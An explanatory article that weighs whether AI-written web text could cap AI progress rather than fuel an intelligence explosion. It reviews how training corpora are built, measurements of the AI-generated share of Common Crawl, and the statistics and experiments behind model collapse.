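# Could an AI-saturated internet produce an intelligence ceiling instead of an intelligence explosion?

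## What would an intelligence ceiling be, and how could the web cause one?

An intelligence ceiling is a lasting level of capability beyond which artificial intelligence (AI) stops improving, or improves ever more slowly, because what AI models can learn from is limited. An intelligence explosion is accelerating progress caused by AI improving the process that produces better AI. An explosion could later reach a ceiling, so the dispute is largely about which comes first and how high the ceiling is.

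The worry about a ceiling comes from the way developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn largely from text on the web, and people now use them to write some of that text. *Future of AI Models* (2025) describes how AI text spreads online and enters scraped training sets, so that successive models reinforce their own patterns and rare information gradually disappears. Researchers call this progressive loss of quality or diversity model collapse.

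### How developers make a language model

Building a training corpus starts with a web crawl, a bulk copy of web pages. The best-known public crawl is Common Crawl. Most of a raw crawl is useless for training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose corpus came mostly from Common Crawl. Rule-based filters removed 76% of the crawled pages, and a language filter then removed another 2.5%.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the remaining steps in unusual detail. The team combined several crawls with Wikipedia, legal texts, patents and scientific papers. It identified each crawled page's language, blocked unwanted web addresses, cleaned the text line by line, deleted personal information and removed duplicates. Three automatic classifiers then scored 7.75 billion web documents,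 and each document's highest score determined its quality tier. The top tier held about 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Then comes pretraining, the first stage of training and by volume of text the largest. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises

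*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave it in light of everything before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss; a token to which it gave one in a thousand adds about 6.9. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or usefulness. It rewards agreement with the training text, whoever or whatever wrote that text. The largest K2 model, with 375 billion parameters, went through 15.1 trillion tokens in this way.

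The K2 Team followed this with "mid-training" on another 1.9 trillion tokens, which was the same exercise with longer and more carefully chosen documents. The last stage was post-training, which shapes a pretrained model with demonstrations, preferences or rewards. The K2 model worked in settings such as a search engine or a sandboxed computer, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. A verifier is anything, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment or a person, that judges an output by a standard other than the model's own likelihoods.

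Mid- and post-training have started to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. Much of this later training uses artificial tasks with rewards, which a developer can produce without crawling the web.

### Synthetic data, on purpose and by accident

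Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, and developers deliberately make a lot of it. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2 pretraining data are synthetic. The K2 team had two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, and had GPT-OSS write 259 million programming tasks. The team warns that at this scale synthetic data "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns", so it varied the prompts by randomly drawing topic, difficulty, framing and other attributes. Even so, GPT-OSS ended 73% of its programming tasks with "Good luck!", and the team had to remove the phrase.

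Other synthetic data arrive unasked. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and any crawl that runs past that date can sweep up pages that such a model wrote. The developers of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used Common Crawl data up to October 2025. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl as well as the company's own crawler, which collected pages between March 2024 and July 2026. Filters like the K2 Team's select for language, cleanliness and quality, and a fluent page by a machine can pass on all three counts. (Anthropic also lists licensed datasets, chats from users who allow it, deliberately made synthetic data and physical texts, so the open web is one source among several.)

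A team that commissions synthetic text knows which model wrote it and can vary it, check it or throw it away, but synthetic text collected in a web crawl is unlabelled. The ceiling argument is mainly about this unlabelled text, because nobody chose it and its share of the crawl depends on what millions of people decide to post.

A shortage of human text makes the problem more pressing. Genewein and colleagues point out that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that can meaningfully improve them, a limit often called the data wall. Text could run short even if the web were not polluted, and the reverse is also possible. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) connects the two problems, arguing that good human data are finite, the web is filling with AI output, and relying heavily on that output may reduce diversity and reinforce errors.

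### Where the idea of an explosion comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (reprinted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations).

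Good had considered the opposite outcome, a "ceiling to the intelligence of machines", three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning far faster than any science had ever moved. But he allowed that people might have to settle for machines with an immense memory and only a little intelligence, which would translate languages, search information and write music that gifted people would find uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

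The modern version needs no new hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought describes a system that could do all of AI research, including posing questions, running experiments and building the next model. Many copies of it could look for better architectures, training methods and data on existing computers, and each improvement would make the copies better at finding the next. Forethought calls the resulting acceleration a software intelligence explosion. It happens only if this feedback outpaces the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

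In Good's version and in Forethought's, the feedback comes from the process of improvement, not from the volume of text that machines produce. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the point in terms of training in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Suppose a new model learns only to reproduce the old one's output. If training succeeds perfectly, the new model is the same as the old one. If training is imperfect, the new model differs, but nothing in the procedure makes the difference an improvement. That requires a way to distinguish improvements from other changes, such as an experiment or a proof checker.

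Model output can still contribute to an explosion under the right conditions. Genewein and colleagues list three ways AI could improve AI: better code and designs, better data, and better division of labour among many systems. Their example for data is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by learning from games against itself. The rules determined who won, so every game provided information about which moves work. Unchecked web pages provide no comparable signal, however many there are, so a web full of AI text is not evidence that an explosion has begun.

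### Three strengths of the ceiling claim

People who predict a ceiling disagree about what form it would take. The most dramatic prediction is that new models will get worse. Snoswell (2024), in *What is 'model collapse'?*, describes this to general readers as a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems "get progressively dumber" as AI-generated data spread across the internet. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) says self-training will most likely lead to collapse rather than superintelligence. It bases this claim on Zenil's work, but the current version of that work is more cautious. Zenil and colleagues deny that synthetic data are intrinsically destructive and hold that the outcome depends on how each round of training uses them.

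Even if new models got worse, people could keep using the old ones, because a trained model is a fixed set of numbers. As a reader commented under the Hackaday article, developers can delete a new model that turns out worse and restore the old one. If successors kept failing, the best available model would stay as capable as before, but its knowledge of the world would become increasingly dated.

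A more moderate version is a plateau near the best human work. Tom's Guide's *The 'Hapsburg AI' effect* describes AI that keeps improving at narrow skills but stops making broad, surprising leaps. The reasoning is that text records what people have worked out, so a perfect imitator of text ends up about as good as the people who wrote it. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related hypothesis, the "abstraction barrier", which holds that systems that learn from human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. A web with no AI text could produce the same plateau, and recycled AI text would at most bring it sooner or set it lower.

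In the mildest version, progress continues but does not accelerate. *The End of AI Exponentiation* takes this position. On this view, AI could still pass human ability in every field, but later than forecasters of an explosion expect. Strictly, this is a ceiling only if the gains keep shrinking, because steady progress would rule out an explosion without imposing an upper limit.

In simple terms, the three versions differ in how gains compare with losses. Each new generation of models gains something from better algorithms, fresh human writing and checked results but, according to the ceiling argument, loses something by learning from its predecessors' output. If the losses are larger, new models get worse. If gains and losses are equal, capability levels off. If gains exceed losses by a constant amount, progress is steady. An explosion requires better AI to keep increasing the net gain each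 year.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for a ceiling that the web causes runs as follows.

1. *AI text fills the web.* Models write a large and rising share of the pages that crawlers can reach.
2. *That text enters training sets.* Developers do not, or cannot, keep it out when they filter a crawl.
3. *Training on it loses information.* A model that learns from another model's output ends up with a poorer picture of the original human material, above all of its tail, meaning the uncommon facts, words and viewpoints.
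4. *Nothing else makes up the loss.* Old human text, new human writing, selection, verifiers and fresh measurements of the world together supply too little to offset it.
5. *Progress in AI depends on those data.* Developers have no other route to better models that would carry on once the web stopped being a good teacher.

If all five premises hold, capability reaches a ceiling. The size of the loss in premise 3 and of the shortfall in premise 4 determines how low that ceiling is and whether new models get worse or stop improving.

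Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 would be true and premise 2 false if AI text flooded the web but crawlers mostly collected pages that people wrote, or if developers relied on archives from before 2022. AI text could also enter the corpus in bulk but do little harm, if people had picked out and corrected the best of it before posting. Or it could do real harm that the older human text in the same corpus repairs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data. If such progress can continue on a fixed stock of text, premise 5 would fail, because a spoiled web would hinder developers without stopping them.

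The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. A survey of web pages provides evidence about the first premise but almost none about the third, which requires statistics and experiments in which researchers train models on model output. The fifth depends on how AI research works and where its gains come from.

Refuting the argument would not show that an intelligence explosion is coming. Genewein and colleagues list other factors that could limit progress, including the cost of ever larger computing facilities, the growing difficulty of research, the lack of good tests for abilities beyond the human range, and a decision to slow down. Any of these could hold AI back even if the web contained no more AI-generated content than it did in 2020.

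## How much of the web is written by AI, and how much of that reaches training sets?

The first two premises of the ceiling argument, that AI text fills the web and that it enters training sets, can be tested by direct measurement. Estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half. Much of that spread depends on whether researchers counted every page in a crawl, only recent pages, whole websites, or only articles. There has been much less research on how much AI text enters training sets.

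### Counting pages

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US-based Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. Pew ran the pages through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI writing or editing. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed such signs.

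Many pages in that sample are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%. This second figure is less reliable because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code and, as Pew Research Center notes, those pages are not a random subset of the web.

The share of pages flagged as AI-written varies widely by type of site. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov (about five of 669 pages). In 2021 and 2022, when the web held very little AI text, it still flagged about 1% of pages overall. That roughly indicates how often it mistakes human writing for AI, so perhaps one of July's ten percentage points is error.

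Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material. They took 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and used the oldest saved copy of each web address. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran the text through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's 35% is only loosely comparable, because it covers everything published between ChatGPT's release and July 2026.

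The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026. AI wrote most of the text in 36% of the articles published a year after ChatGPT's launch and in about half of those published in early 2025. The share then stayed near 50% for five quarters. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing their use of AI because AI articles do poorly in search results. Graphite advises companies on search traffic, so it knows this market but also has a commercial interest in it. Its sample leaves out shop listings, forum threads and home pages, and people may be more likely to use a chatbot for articles than for those.

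Even Graphite's figure is far below an early forecast. Europol, the European police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

### What detectors get wrong

A detector flags some human pages and misses some AI pages. Suppose AI wrote a share *p* of all pages. If the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *e* of the rest, the share it flags in total is

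*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, so that *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

False positives matter most when AI text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives an example in which AI dominates 5% of sites, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. About a sixth of the flagged sites are then mistakes. To reduce such mistakes, He and Govindan judged whole websites from 15 pages each, which cut the error rate on human-written sites to 0.12%. One of the remaining mistakes was a site that hosts the Bible. Detectors tend to mistake text that language models have memorised for text that they generated. By this method, the share of sites sampled from Common Crawl whose prose is mostly AI-generated rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in January to July 2026. He and Govindan call this a lower bound because their free detector misses text from the newest models.

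*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough correction for detector error. The team scored 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, using Open Pangram on every page and a second, unrelated detector on pages with English text. Thirty of the crawls predate 2022, and the team treated any flag in those as a false positive. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages in these older crawls. A commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 old pages, which is good evidence that those flags were errors and not early AI text.

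After correcting for both kinds of error, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of all pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They estimate 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The estimate for pages with no English is the least reliable because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the non-English AI text in the team's tests, which made the correction large.

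Pew's 10% and this 32.8% describe English pages from the same archive, a month apart, and both teams used Open Pangram. AI text that the detector missed explains only a little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector catches about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. With that rate, Pew's 10% flagged and a 1% baseline, the formula gives *p* ≈ 13%. The two teams also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the captures in the archive. If Pew's sample had the same proportion of short pages, and AI wrote none of them, the corrected 13% would become about 22% of the longer pages.

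That still leaves a gap of about 11 points. The teams used different cut-off scores, and Pew ran the detector on the full text of each page, including menus and footers that may have diluted AI-written passages. A range of 10 to 33% for English pages is therefore safer than either figure alone. Both studies rank the types of site in the same order. Visokay and colleagues find the highest rate on .com (29.5%), a lower one on .org (14.6%) and the lowest on .edu and .gov (about 6%).

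### Stock and flow

Separating the stock of pages from the flow makes the estimates look less contradictory. The stock is everything in a crawl, and the flow is what people and machines have added recently.

| Source | What the share refers to | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl (stock) | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All longer pages in a crawl (stock) | August 2026 | 24% |
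| He and Govindan | English prose websites in crawls (stock) | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites (flow) | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles (flow) | Early 2026 | 50% |

Pew's estimates that AI wrote 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT and about 10% of the whole crawl are consistent if those newer pages make up 29% of the crawl (0.35 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10). The 29% is inferred from the other two figures; nobody measured it, since most pages have no date. If AI keeps writing 35% of new pages, its share of the whole crawl will rise as they accumulate, reaching 17.5% when they are half of the crawl and 26% when they are three quarters, but it can never pass 35%.

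How fast the AI share of a web crawl rises depends on how quickly its pages are replaced. If new pages replace 15% of the crawl each year, AI writes 35% of the new pages, and the pages dropped have the same AI share as the whole crawl, then next year's AI share is 0.85 times this year's plus 0.15 × 35%. Starting from 10%, the share rises by a smaller amount each year, to 13.8% after one year, 16.9% after two, about 24% after five and about 30% after ten.

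Visokay and colleagues find that growth in the AI share of all pages has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. If the plateau Graphite found in articles held for all kinds of page, this would be hard to explain unless new pages were replacing old ones in the crawl much faster. More likely, AI's share is still growing among pages that are not articles, or site owners are using AI to rewrite old pages. The plateau in articles is therefore weak evidence that the AI share of the whole web is close to its limit.

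### What the AI pages are like

For the ceiling argument, the variety of AI text matters as well as its quantity. Dolezal and colleagues converted each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar pairs of pages were, on a scale where identical pages score 1. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for pairs of other pages. Both averages are close to zero because two random web pages are usually about unrelated things. Pages were also more similar overall in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47), which is consistent with the concern that AI text narrows what the web covers.

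The data did not support two other fears. To test accuracy, the team used a model to extract factual claims from the sampled sites, and 50 people checked them against reliable sources. The share of false claims did not rise with the share of AI text. Writing style also did not become significantly more uniform, although 83% of the Americans the team surveyed leaned towards believing that it had.

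These tests are weak, though. With 33 monthly data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and the one for style was 0.24, so the tests could easily have missed a modest effect. They could also produce spurious correlations, because AI text increased over nearly the whole period and would correlate with anything else that changed on the web over those years, including the rise in similarity.

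### From a crawl to a corpus

Developers discard most of a crawl before training. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that menu text, gibberish and duplicates can all make a model worse. The AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open corpus, from Common Crawl, using much the same basic cleaning as the K2 Team. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps and puts the resulting corpus at 15 trillion tokens.

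Hugging Face's technical post *FineWeb* describes FineWeb-Edu, a stricter edition of its web dataset. The team had Meta's Llama 3 grade 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Keeping only pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher removed 92% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

None of these steps looks for AI authorship, but each can change the AI share. Deduplication may well raise it. *Olmo 3* describes starting with 252.6 billion documents and removing exact copies across the whole collection, then near-copies. An old page captured by twenty crawls is reduced to one copy, while AI-written pages are more likely to survive because a chatbot words each one differently. FineWeb removes near-duplicates only within each crawl, so an old page can remain once for every crawl that captured it, which keeps the human share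 higher.

Pooling many years of crawls lowers the AI share. If a corpus draws equally on 90 crawls, and AI wrote an average of 12% of the 30 made since ChatGPT's release and none of the other 60, AI wrote only 4% of the total. The 35% that Dolezal and colleagues report is for new websites, and a corpus that reaches back a decade would contain much less. They conclude from that figure that future models will inevitably train on data that is to a large extent AI-generated, which doesn't account for the older text.

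The amount of AI text in a training set also depends on how the developer weights its sources. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central. Roughly four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021 came from the two least central groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore take in less AI text than the crawl average, while one who keeps everything in English will take in more.

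A lot of AI text passes ordinary quality filters. He and Govindan applied the filter from Dolma, an open training corpus, before looking for AI text. Of their 50 million recent pages, 20.7% passed this filter and checks for language, length and duplicated text. Their figure of 20.9% for machine-dominated sites covers only sites with at least 15 of these remaining pages, so it describes text that a real training pipeline could accept.

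In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector on finished corpora, namely FineWeb-Edu and the unaltered web text in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. In both, the average estimated probability of AI authorship was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. Phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. This supports premise 2 directly, at least for open corpora. But the detector scores were not corrected for error, so they show a trend and not the percentage of text written by AI. Neither team ran one detector on the same crawl before and after filtering, so their results can't show whether filtering lowers or raises the share of AI text.

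Commercial developers' crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's. Sina's *AI正在撕裂互联网，AI现在只能吃垃圾食品* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Forbes China item, reports that a Northwestern University study found that one in six websites fetched by AI crawlers is AI-generated. That is close to He and Govindan's figure, but it deserves little weight because it comes from a second-hand summary.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), who built Nemotron-CC, point out that strict filters like FineWeb-Edu's discard about 90% of the data. That leaves too little for very long training runs, such as the 15-trillion-token run for Meta's Llama 3.1. A developer short of text therefore has a reason to relax the filters and let in more of the recent web.

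### The same model on different crawls

If AI text in crawls already did serious harm, models trained on recent crawls should be worse than models trained on old ones. Hugging Face made this comparison in 2024. For each Common Crawl snapshot, it trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters, each on a separate random sample of 27 billion tokens, after basic filtering and deduplication. It then compared all 192 models on standard benchmarks.

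Hugging Face found that models trained on some web crawls were much better than those trained on others, but could not establish why. Models trained on the most recent crawls performed well. The frequency of words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve" and "it's important to note", was roughly constant across crawls until early 2023 and then climbed steeply. Hugging Face concluded that the extra AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped, but that larger training runs could turn out differently.

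This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the idea that any AI text in a crawl spoils it. But the crawls contained little AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in February and March 2024 AI text was on 7% of .com pages and about 2% of .edu pages, a fraction of the level in 2026. Each model also learned from only one crawl, so the test does not cover repeated rounds of training on earlier models' output. And benchmark averages mostly reflect common knowledge and skills, so they could stay high even if a model lost rare facts.

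Thomas and colleagues ran a newer version of the experiment. For each year of three filtered corpora, they trained the same 411-million-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens and tested how well it predicted text from every other year. They reported the excess loss, which is the model's prediction error on a given year's text minus the error of the model trained on that year. The excess grew steadily with the distance between the two years. It was larger for models trained on older text and tested on newer text than the other way round.

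This measures how well a model's training data match the year of the test, regardless of who wrote the text. If AI wrote part of the 2025 test set, a model trained on 2025 pages has an advantage because it has seen AI text, even if it learned nothing useful from it. The result is relevant to one way of avoiding the ceiling, which is to train only on archives from before 2022. Such a model would fit current writing less well, and the mismatch would grow every year. Thomas and colleagues also compared training on all years up to a cut-off with training on only the last five of those years. Models trained on the last five years usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints.

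Neither experiment separates the effect of AI text from other changes between crawls. Topics shift, pages get longer, and Common Crawl sometimes changes which sites it visits, as it did in 2017, when the number of distinct sites in FineWeb doubled. To isolate the effect of AI text, researchers have to keep the human text the same and set the amount of AI text themselves.

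## Why do models get worse when trained on their own output?

In the simplest controlled experiment, a researcher trains a model on human text, has it generate a corpus of the same size, trains a second model on that corpus alone, and repeats. Researchers call this "replacement" because each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. No developer builds commercial models this way, but the best-known evidence for model collapse comes from such experiments.

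*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) divides the damage into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tail of the original data. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variety.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of error. One of them, statistical approximation error, arises because a corpus is a finite sample of what a model could have written, so some items appear too often by chance and others too seldom or not at all. The next model learns these sampling errors, and its own output adds new ones. This kind of error would disappear with an infinite corpus.

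Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data from two bell curves has the wrong shape however much data there is, and it can put probability in the gap between the two groups. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the first model's output has a shape that the second model can represent. It does more harm in combination with other errors, because the false output in the gap becomes training data and later rounds can distort it further.

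Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. The usual training method, which adjusts a model in many small steps, favours some solutions over others, and the training objective may differ slightly from what the developer wants. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. If every generation uses the same procedure, it can skew the models in the same direction each time.

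Errors that always point in the same direction are more dangerous than random ones because they accumulate faster. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which the sample size determines the length of each step and the learning procedure determines its direction. In its simplest example, each model estimates the mean of a bell curve with variance 1 from *n* samples of the previous model's output. Every round adds 1/*n* to the expected squared error, so the typical error after *T* rounds is √(*T*/*n*). With 10,000 samples per round, the typical error is 0.01 after one round and 0.1 after a hundred. A procedure that was off by 0.01 in the same direction every time would be off by 1 after a hundred rounds.

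A more powerful model does not reliably prevent this decline. Shumailov and colleagues note that its extra flexibility can cancel out sampling noise but can also reproduce it more faithfully.

Developers further distort a model's output through the settings they use to generate text. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) point to two common settings in *A Tale of Tails*. Top-*p* sampling picks only from the most probable next tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 90%. Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens even more probable. Both settings tend to make text more coherent, but they also shrink the tail of improbable tokens.

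### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a corpus has *N* words, one particular word occurs *k* times in it, and a model does nothing but reproduce word frequencies. The model writes *N* new words, each an independent draw. Each draw misses the word with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so the chance that the new corpus lacks it altogether is

(1 − *k*/*N*)ᴺ ≈ *e*⁻ᵏ.

That is 37% for a word that occurred once, 14% for two occurrences, 0.7% for five and less than one in 20,000 for ten. The size of the corpus cancels out, so only the number of occurrences matters.

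A rare word can also appear two or three times in the new corpus by chance, and on average its count stays the same. Any other count can still rise or fall, but a count of zero is permanent because the next model cannot write a word that is missing from its training data.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens over many rounds. The chance that a rare word is still present after *t* rounds is approximately

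1 − exp(−*k* *g*ₜ), with *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₜ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₜ).

The values of *g* run 1, 0.63, 0.47, 0.37 and so on, always between 1/*t* and 3/*t*. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 58% | 9% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

How long a word lasts is therefore roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original corpus. A common word that appeared *k* times has a 50% chance of disappearing within about 2.9*k* rounds, so one that appeared 1,000 times would probably last well over 2,000 rounds.

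The corpus stays the same size as words vanish because the remaining words are repeated more often. After ten rounds, 84% of the words that originally occurred once are gone, and the other 16% occur about six times each on average. The same amount of text therefore covers fewer things.

Suresh and colleagues tested their formula on simple language models that predict each word from the few before it. They started from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and generated a million tokens in each round. The formula strictly applies only to models of single-word frequencies, but it also closely matched the number of distinct tokens that remained in these models.

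### How a bell curve narrows

Something similar happens when a model learns a range of values instead of a list of words. In a simple case, each new model is a bell curve with the mean and variance of *n* samples drawn from the previous curve. Suresh and colleagues show that each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, χ²ₙ₋₁/(*n* − 1), where χ²ₙ₋₁ is a chi-squared variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Although this factor averages exactly 1, the variance eventually shrinks to nothing.

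The reason is that the factors multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is a small loss. For these factors, the average logarithm is about −1/*n*, so the typical variance after *t* rounds is

σ²ₜ ≈ σ²₀ exp(−*t*/*n*).

With 100 samples per round, about 90% of the variance remains after ten rounds, 37% after a hundred and 0.7% after five hundred. Collapse takes on the order of *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of samples per round. When Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 such runs, the spread shrank towards zero in every run, and the means settled at different values.

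Averages over many runs can give a misleading picture of this process. Xu and colleagues studied a version in which the mean is known and only the variance has to be estimated. The expected squared error of the variance after *T* rounds is

[(1 + 2/*n*)ᵀ − 1] σ⁴.

For 100 samples and 500 rounds, that is about 20,000 times σ⁴, even though the variance has almost vanished in a typical run. The average is so large because the variance exploded in a few runs. Someone who looked only at average error would conclude that the models were becoming wildly unstable, but in a typical run they repeat nearly the same value.

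Shumailov and colleagues proved that both processes end in total collapse. The word model eventually repeats a single word forever, and the chance that it settles on a given word equals that word's share of the original corpus. The bell curve loses all its variance. The proofs assume that each new model is trained only on the previous model's output. The published paper misstated this condition because of a wrong symbol, which *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) replaced.

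### What this means for trillions of tokens

Total collapse from sampling error alone is too slow to matter for a corpus of trillions of tokens. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the expected number of rounds before the word model collapses completely is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They estimate the stock of public text at around a quadrillion tokens. If the word model were realistic, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

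The same holds for moderately rare items. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a word that makes up one token in a billion occurs 15,000 times. By the survival formula, it would have an even chance of disappearing only after more than 40,000 generations.

Growing corpora slow the process further. Xu and colleagues show that if the number of samples doubles each round, the expected squared error in their example of the mean never exceeds 2/*n*, twice what the first round alone produces. Growth by a fixed amount each round would not keep the error bounded, and if the learning procedure is biased, the corpus has to grow faster still. Real corpora have grown, though unevenly. Schaeffer and colleagues list 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

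A larger corpus does not protect the rarest items. A fact that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single round, whether the corpus holds a million tokens or a quadrillion. A larger corpus raises the count of an existing item, but it also adds new items that occur only once. The word model probably also understates this loss, because it can reproduce a word after one occurrence, while a language model may need many occurrences of a fact before it can reproduce it.

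Larger samples also don't prevent the loss of variance caused by the settings used to generate text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) represents these settings by a number λ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the variance each time a model generates data. If λ is 0.9, about 35% of the variance is left after ten rounds, even with unlimited samples. With a trillion samples, sampling error would remove only about one part in a hundred billion of the variance over the same ten rounds. So if large models did collapse within a few generations, finite sampling would probably not be the main cause, and biased generation and imperfect learning would be more likely.

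### Early experiments with text

In the most famous test on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion, 3,000 times as many. They fine-tuned the pretrained OPT-125M, meaning they trained it further, on real articles from WikiText-2. This lowered its perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

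The team then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on these predictions, which formed a new dataset of the same size. They continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

Later models performed worse than the first, but still far better than the model before fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues, who examined the graph in the 2023 version, describe perplexity that rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Both accounts can be right if the rise of 20 to 28 points refers to the peak. The first model's perplexity was 34, so the later models levelled off at 38 to 51, compared with 115 before fine-tuning.

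The samples look much worse than you would expect from those numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that such repetition was causing the collapse, so they penalised it and ran the test again. The models then chose less suitable words to avoid repeating themselves, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

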